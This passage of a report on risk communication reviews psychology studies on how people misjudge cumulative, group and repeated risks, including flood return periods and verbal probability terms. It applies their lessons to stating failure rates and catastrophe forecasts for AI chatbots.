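| Vitamin deficiency harming 21 proteins, total 96% but not stated | None | 1.39 |
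| Same | Pie chart | 0.87 |
| Two kinds of pollen, total 86% | None | 0.85 |
| Same | A similar sum to solve first | 0.37 |

The three flea results come from separate experiments with about 400 people each, so comparing them is less reliable than comparing randomly assigned groups. The vitamin experiment (400 people) and the pollen experiment (about 600) assigned the help at random. The help reduced the effect there too, but much of the effect remained, especially when readers had to add up 21 numbers themselves. In a supplementary experiment, stating the flea risks as frequencies also weakened but did not eliminate the effect, a more encouraging result for frequencies than the one from Dublin.

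Ingendahl and colleagues accept that confusion may not be the whole explanation. They advise presenting the probabilities of separate pathways in an easily understood form, or leaving them out.

Listing the causes of a risk can make it seem smaller or larger. Support theory, an account of probability judgement, generally predicts that it will seem larger, because the list brings to mind possibilities that people would otherwise overlook. *One Too Many?* reports three studies in which people used the number of risk factors in a situation as a cue to how likely harm was. When a list makes a risk seem smaller, the reason may be the low percentage beside each cause. If so, a risk report that describes eight routes to catastrophe and calls each one very unlikely could lead some readers to underestimate the total risk, while a list without ratings might alarm them.

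### Feeling safer in a larger group

The number of people exposed to a danger can also distort how each of them judges their own risk. In 1998, the psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi asked Japanese students to imagine facing dangers alone or in a group, such as visiting a city with an infectious disease. The students rated their own risk lower when more people were exposed, even though the size of the group did not affect it. Yamaguchi called this the group-diffusion effect and suggested that people were misapplying the sensible rule that there is safety in numbers.

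In *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, Price and Matthews (2009) found the same effect among 31 students in California. The students imagined eating contaminated restaurant food or drinking polluted water, alone or as one of 10, 100 or 1,000 people. Every question stated each person's chance of falling ill, either 1% or 20%. The students still rated their own chance lower when more people were exposed.

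A second experiment, with 38 students, replaced the danger with a lottery in which everyone in a room had the same stated chance of winning or losing $50. On average, students thought they were less likely to be picked from a larger group, whether they stood to win or lose. Feeling safer in a crowd should not have made winning seem less likely. A few students did become more optimistic about both winning and losing in larger groups, as a feeling of safety would predict.

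Price and Matthews therefore propose that people give too much weight to whichever number stands out, which in their earlier questions was the size of the group. The last experiment tested this by showing 88 students the probability and varying which other numbers they saw with it.

| Numbers shown besides the probability | Effect of a larger group on perceived personal risk |
|---|---|
| People exposed | Lower |
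| People exposed and people expected to fall ill | None |
| People expected to fall ill | Higher |

The students marked a "gut feeling" on a scale without numbers, so they may not have miscalculated the probability they had just read. But feelings may matter more than calculations when people decide whether to worry. Users could likewise feel safer after hearing that a chatbot has a billion users, or less safe after hearing that it will give a million harmful replies, although neither number alone changes anyone's personal risk.

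### Do people underestimate cumulative risk?

People sometimes underestimate cumulative risk and sometimes overestimate it. They underestimate it when they choose between bets, average several risks, or assume that the risk over many years is the same as over one. People who multiply a single risk by the number of repetitions, or who add the same number of victims each time, overestimate it once the total is large. A study of flood risk found one group that underestimated cumulative risk and another that overestimated it.

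Averaging all participants' answers can hide the difference between people who underestimate cumulative risk and people who overestimate it. For example, a 10% yearly risk adds up to about a 65% chance of at least one event in ten years. If half of the participants answered 10% and the other half answered 100%, the average would be 55%, wrongly suggesting that participants typically underestimate the risk by a small amount.

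The errors also differ greatly in size. People who multiply a small risk by the number of uses, stopping at 100%, overestimate the total risk by a factor of at most about 1.6, but those who give the risk of a single use as the total can underestimate it by almost any factor. For a one-in-a-million failure over a million uses, their answer is about 630,000 times too low. Underestimators are therefore the greater concern for very heavily used technologies, even if overestimators are more numerous.

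Feedback, step-by-step questions and a practice sum all improved people's answers, but the researchers tested people soon after the training and on very similar problems. It is unclear whether the benefit would last, or whether people would recognise the same problem in a news story.

These studies give little evidence on whether expertise helps, because most tested students or online volunteers. Intelligence and education are clearly not enough. The diarist Samuel Pepys had to ask Isaac Newton whether getting at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, and at least three with 18 are equally likely. The expected number of sixes is one for every six dice in each case, but the probabilities are 67%, 62% and 60%. AI researchers can also confuse expected counts with probabilities, as Angell and colleagues did in their footnote on harmful outputs.

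None of the experiments described here was about AI. Their participants also had an easier task than someone judging the risk from a chatbot, because they were given a rate, the events were independent, and there were rarely more than a few dozen occasions. The public seldom has a rate for catastrophic AI failures, the failures may share a cause, and the occasions run into the billions. People who use a chatbot every day have also had many single conversations that went well, which could strongly anchor their estimates.

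## Ways of stating cumulative risk and how well they work

Few people can add up a repeated risk correctly, so the obvious remedy is to give them the total. In most experiments, people who are told the risk over a long period take more precautions than people who are told the risk for one trip or one year. But taking more precautions doesn't prove that they understand the risk better, and some formats alarm or reassure readers without telling them anything new.

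### One trip or a lifetime of driving

In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suggested that drivers thought about one trip at a time. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. People often ignore dangers that rare. In an earlier experiment by the same group, players managing an imaginary farm could insure against several hazards with the same expected loss. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of a ruinous loss, while 73% insured against a 25% chance of a much smaller one.

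A driver who makes 800 trips a year for fifty years makes 40,000 trips, with about a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. In one study, 79 people, mostly students, saw either these lifetime risks or the risks of a single trip. In the single-trip group, 10% expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

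These results don't isolate the effect of the numbers, because each group also read a short argument that probably caused some of the difference. The single-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". Participants also reported only what they expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that years of safe trips might gradually weaken the new attitude.

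They thought drivers and safety officials each had a point. A belt almost never helps on a given trip, but a small rise in belt use across the country is certain to save many lives. Similarly, one user of a chatbot with a very low failure rate can reasonably ignore the risk from the next message, but the developer has to plan for failures among billions of messages.

### The "100-year flood"

Engineers often describe a flood by its return period, the average time between floods at least that large. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. In EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, the hydrologist Richard Vogel explains that the label gives many people a false sense of security, partly because they mistake the average for a fixed interval. ASCE (2026), the American civil engineers' society, points out that the chance of at least one such flood is about 26%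 over 30 years. Over a century it is 63%, so more than a third of centuries would pass without a "100-year flood".

Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn (2017), in *Expressing flood likelihood*, tested how much the labels on flood levels matter. They gave 243 students information about an imaginary creek. Each student saw flood levels labelled with return periods, yearly percentages, or only the letters A, B and C. Half of each group read that the last flood of the "ten-year" size happened last year, and half that it happened ten years ago.

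Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if there had not been one recently, as though it were due. Students who saw only letters made the opposite mistake, thinking a recent flood made another more likely. Students who saw percentages were the least prone to either error. According to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, a second survey of 803 people found the same pattern, with an even stronger "flood is due" effect. People who saw percentages still tended to overestimate the risk, but by less than the others, and they were about as concerned for the residents as the others were.

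An AI company that described a failure as "once in ten years" would invite the same misreading. After one such failure, some readers would expect ten years without another.

An average interval also depends on how many people are exposed, which can hide the risk to each person. Weinstein, Kolb and Goldstein (1996), in *Using Time Intervals Between Expected Events to Communicate Risk Magnitudes*, asked 705 homeowners about cancer-causing arsenic in drinking water. The risk to each person was either one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and the water supplied either a town of 2,000 or a city of 200,000. Some homeowners also read how often to expect a death, which ranged from every four months in the city at the higher risk to every 3,500 years in the town at the lower risk.

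Adding the interval made the danger seem smaller in the town and made no difference in the city. These framing effects were nearly as large as the effect of a real hundredfold difference in risk. By the same logic, a model with a thousand users would go far longer between failures than an identical model with a billion users, and could seem safer even though the risk per message is the same.

### One year or thirty

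A yearly percentage doesn't suggest that the event happens on a schedule, but readers still have to work out the risk over many years. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people who were told the risk of flooding over a period such as 30 years judged it more dangerous than people who were told the risk for one year. *University student flood risk perceptions and flood probability knowledge in Greater Sydney* similarly reports that students thought floods were more likely when an equivalent probability was stated for a longer period.

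A stronger reaction to "26% over 30 years" than to "1% a year" need not be an overreaction, even though the two describe the same risk. The best evidence for this comes from *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices* (De La Maza, Davis and colleagues, 2019). Participants' estimates of cumulative flood risk fell into two groups, one far too low and one moderately too high. The people whose estimates were too low also made riskier choices about insurance. Stating the cumulative risk for relevant periods, instead of the annual risk, improved both the estimates and the choices. If the cumulative figure had merely frightened people, it would have made the high estimates worse.

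In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues argue that the usual practice of giving only the annual risk could lead people to accept a danger they would refuse if they fully understood it.

Six online experiments published in 2020 tested whether stating a risk over a longer period still helps after people have experience with the risk. In the basic version, participants had $95 and made the same choice in each of 15 rounds. They could pay 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. In the later versions, the payment was a flood insurance premium. One participant in 100 played for real money. Some participants saw the 1% risk for a single round, and others saw the 26% chance of at least one loss in 30 rounds.

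The 30-round figure raised the share of people who paid for protection by about 12 percentage points in the basic version and by 12 to 15 points in two versions about floods. Among residents of flood-prone American counties, the increase was only 6 points, perhaps because 72% of those who saw the yearly risk already bought insurance. The effect generally lasted all 15 rounds, even though most participants had at most one flood during the game. In the flood-prone counties, it disappeared after a flood in the fourth round and returned only after the eleventh.

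The fifth experiment compared longer and shorter periods, all based on the same 1% yearly risk.

| Risk as stated | Increase in first-round insurance purchases, compared with "1% in one year" |
|---|---|
| 5% over 5 years | 14 points |
| 10% over 10 years | 16 points |
| 26% over 30 years | 17 points |
| 87% over 200 years | 17 points |

Nearly all of the effect came from going from one year to five, since the differences between the four longer periods were too small to be reliable. With the five- and ten-year figures, however, purchases dipped just after the fifth or tenth round, as if some people thought the danger had passed. Readers of an AI safety case could make the same mistake when a deployment window ends and the developer extends it.

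The 45-cent premium in these experiments equalled the expected loss, so buying insurance was no better on average than going without. When the researchers nearly tripled the premium, fewer people bought insurance, but the 30-year figure still raised purchases by about as much. People may reasonably pay extra to avoid a heavy loss, but because the format promoted fairly priced and expensive insurance equally well, the results are stronger evidence that it persuades people than that it informs them.

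Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, found weaker support for stating risk over a longer period. Bradt asked 331 people how much they would pay to insure a coastal house with a 1% yearly chance of $75,000 in flood damage, an expected loss of $62.50 a month. People who saw the 30-year probability offered about $11 a month more than people who got a short lesson in statistics. But the 30-year figure led to higher offers than the yearly figure alone only when the message also described the people and property at risk and mentioned a destructive hurricane season. With four groups of around 80 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the 30-year figure alone.

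Giving both figures is a reasonable compromise. In the flood-prone counties, people shown both the yearly and the 30-year risk bought insurance about 3 percentage points more often than those shown only the yearly risk, and 2 points less often than those shown only the 30-year risk. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating. The result suggests that adding the yearly figure keeps some people from misreading the 30-year figure while still leaving it useful.

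### "Every day" and "every year"

A count of victims can sound worse when it covers a shorter period. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) gave 46 undergraduates an article about mononucleosis, an infection that spreads through kissing. One version described the risks as occurring every day and the other every year. Students who read the "every day" version put their own chance of infection at 22 out of 100 on average, compared with 5 for the "every year" version. Chandran and Menon attribute the difference to a day feeling closer and more concrete than a year.

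The article gave no case numbers and described only "a significant number" of people affected. A significant number every day implies far more cases than a significant number every year, so the students may have drawn a sensible conclusion.

In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell (2008) found that yearly death counts led to higher average risk ratings than daily ones. They asked 48 students in Sydney to rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once with daily deaths and once with yearly deaths. For cancer, the figures were 100 a day and 36,500 a year. The average rating was 14.5 with yearly figures and 13.2 with daily ones. Most students apparently responded to the larger number without fully allowing for the longer period, but 18 of the 48 gave higher ratings to the daily version.

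A larger English experiment told 770 people aged 45 to 54 the number of bowel cancer cases per hour, per day or per year, and found that the choice of period had no effect on perceived risk. The daily figure did make people more curious, with 57% of those who saw it choosing to read about prevention, compared with 46% in each of the other groups.

When a statement includes a number, giving it per day rather than per year makes a small and unpredictable difference. "Every day" without a number is the version to avoid, because readers have to guess how many cases it means.

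### Words such as "very low"

Some risk reports use words instead of numbers, such as Anthropic's ratings of "low" and "very low". Readers disagree widely about what such phrases mean. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviewed 24 studies in which people translated words into percentages. Their answers for "rare" varied a great deal but averaged 10%. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect officially affects at most one patient in 1,000, so a reader who took the word to mean 10% would overestimate the risk at least a hundredfold.

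Even professionals disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One considered an avalanche "likely" if 8 slopes out of 100 would slide. A possible reason is that even a 10% chance seems high when the result could be fatal. Two careful people could therefore disagree about the same AI risk, with one calling it "low" because such events are rare and the other calling it "high" because the harm would be severe.

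Several organisations have tried to fix the meanings of probability words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three official scales. "Likely" means 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60% to 90% for NATO. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that American intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5% to 20%.

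These scales suit weather forecasts and intelligence assessments better than catastrophes. They are usually symmetrical, so if the top step starts at 99%, the bottom step covers everything below 1%. A one in 200 chance of disaster would get the same label as a one in a billion chance. Aviation regulators avoid this by tying "extremely improbable" to a specific rate, one in a billion per flight hour.

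Publishing a scale that defines probability terms does not ensure that people interpret them as intended. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews research on the IPCC's terms and reports that people's interpretations often differed from the official table, even when they could consult it. They tended to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

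In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended meaning better than words alone and helped people tell low probabilities from high ones. A company could write "very low (below 0.1% over the next six months)" each time it states the risk, or give a range if it can't defend a single number. A reader who takes "very low" to mean 5% when the company means 0.01% is off by a factor of 500, and most honest ranges would be narrower than that.

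### Choosing the horizon

Anyone can make a small risk look certain by choosing a long enough period. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 comes to 1% over a century, 63% over 10,000 years and 99.995% over 100,000 years. All three figures are correct if the rate never changes, but the last two don't help someone deciding what to do this decade.

Readers only partly correct for this. In the last of the 2020 experiments, 2,303 people each saw one of five flood probabilities, from 1% to 87%, over either 10 or 200 years. Far more people bought insurance at 63% than at 1% when the period was ten years, and the increase was about half as large when it was 200 years. That adjustment was much too small, because a 63% chance over 200 years implies only about a twentieth of the yearly risk that a 63% chance over ten years does.

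The researchers suggest that for a very rare event, such as a flood with a 0.1% yearly chance, communicators could give the risk over 200 years, which is 18%. That might get people's attention, but 200 years is longer than any homeowner needs insurance. If the purpose is to inform people, the period should fit the decision they face. Thirty years, the length of a typical mortgage, makes sense for a homeowner. For an AI model, the period could be the time the developer expects to keep it in service. A century is reasonable for a law or treaty that may last that long, provided communicators acknowledge how little anyone knows about the later decades.

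Very short periods mislead in the other direction, by making risks look small. A 1% yearly flood risk is about 0.0027% a day, and a company that reports failures only per query can make almost any product look safe. Writers can avoid both distortions by choosing the period before calculating, giving the rate beside the total, and using the same period for every risk they compare. For example, a 0.1% yearly risk comes to 9.5% over a century, so it is nearly equal to a 10% risk per century, even though the 10% figure sounds a hundred times worse.

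### A worked statement for an AI system

A fair statement of cumulative risk specifies the event, its probability per use, the expected number of uses and the period covered. It also includes whether failures are likely to happen together, how uncertain the risk figure is, and what would change it. If any of these is missing, readers may guess it.

Suppose a chatbot handles a billion interactions a day and recommends a lethal dose of a common medicine once in a billion interactions. If the failures are independent, the figures below all describe this system.

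| Way of stating the risk | Figure |
|---|---|
| Failure rate per interaction | 1 in a billion |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | Practically 100% |
| Expected number of failures | 1 a day, or 365 a year |
| Time to the first failure | 1 day on average, with an even chance by about 17 hours |
| One person's risk in a year, at ten interactions a day | 1 in 270,000 |

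The last row is the most useful for a person deciding whether to use the chatbot. A regulator needs the expected number of failures, because each one could kill somebody. The yearly chance of at least one failure is the least informative figure, because it would still be practically 100% if the developer made the chatbot ten times safer and prevented about 330 failures a year.

People can misread the average time to the first failure as a schedule, as they do with the return period of a flood. If the average is one day, there is still a 5% chance that three days will pass without a failure, and such a gap would not mean that one was due. The figure also depends on how much the product is used. A company with a thousandth of the traffic would wait almost three years on average for its first failure from the same model.

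Now suppose that failures come in bursts. On average, a faulty update causes 100 failures on one day in 100, and there are none on other days. The failure rate is still one in a billion, and the expected number of failures is still one a day. But the chance of any failure on a given day falls from 63% to 1%, and the average wait for the first bad day rises to 100 days. A reader who knew only the failure rate could not tell these two systems apart, though the second needs a way to withdraw an update quickly.

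The rate itself will also be uncertain. If the evidence is compatible with anything from one in 10 billion to one in 100 million, the expected number for the year ranges from about 37 to 3,650. A full statement could then read:

> The company expects this chatbot to recommend a lethal dose of a common medicine about 365 times in the next year, or once in every billion interactions. The true number could plausibly be from 37 to 3,650. The estimate assumes a billion interactions a day and that failures are unrelated, although one faulty update could cause many in a day. The company will revise the estimate if usage grows by more than a tenth, if the model changes, or if reviewers find more than 45 failures in a month.

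The expected number comes first because some readers will remember only one figure. For an irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one over the stated period should come first instead. None of the experiments above tested a statement this detailed, so a company would be wise to ask ordinary readers what they think this one means.

### Turning a forecast for 2100 into a yearly rate

Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give the total risk over a long period, so comparing them with yearly risks requires converting that total into a yearly rate. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance, and the median superforecaster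 gave 2.1%.

From the end of 2022 to the end of 2100 is 78 years. If C is the cumulative risk and T is the number of years, the constant yearly risk that produces it is

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/T).

The equivalent annual risk is 1 − 0.88^(1/78), or about 0.16% (one in 610), for the experts and about 0.03% (one in 3,600) for the superforecasters.

The main assumption is that the risk is the same every year, which the forecasters did not say and probably did not believe. If the experts' entire 12% fell in the first twenty years, the yearly risk would be 0.64% during those years and zero afterwards. A government planning around 0.16% would then underestimate the yearly risk fourfold during those twenty years. If most of the risk came after 2050, 0.16% would be too high for today.

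The conversion to an annual rate also treats uncertainty about a single fact as a risk that recurs every year. An expert might think there is a 12% chance that very capable AI can't be controlled, that catastrophe is nearly certain by 2100 if it can't, and that there is no danger if it can. That expert's forecast for the year 3000 would still be 12%, but applying the annual rate of 0.16% until then would give about 80%.

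Even the 12% figure should come with a date, because the yearly rate behind it reflects what forecasters thought in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That rate is also the middle of a range of opinions, and the experts' rate is about six times the superforecasters'. Reporting only "0.16% a year" would hide this disagreement and make the rate look like a measurement.

Dividing the yearly risk further by the number of interactions would make it even less meaningful. At 365 billion interactions a year, a yearly risk of 0.16% comes to one catastrophe in about 220 trillion interactions. This implies that every conversation is equally likely to cause the disaster, but the danger might come from a model still in training, a developer's internal use or a few determined attackers.
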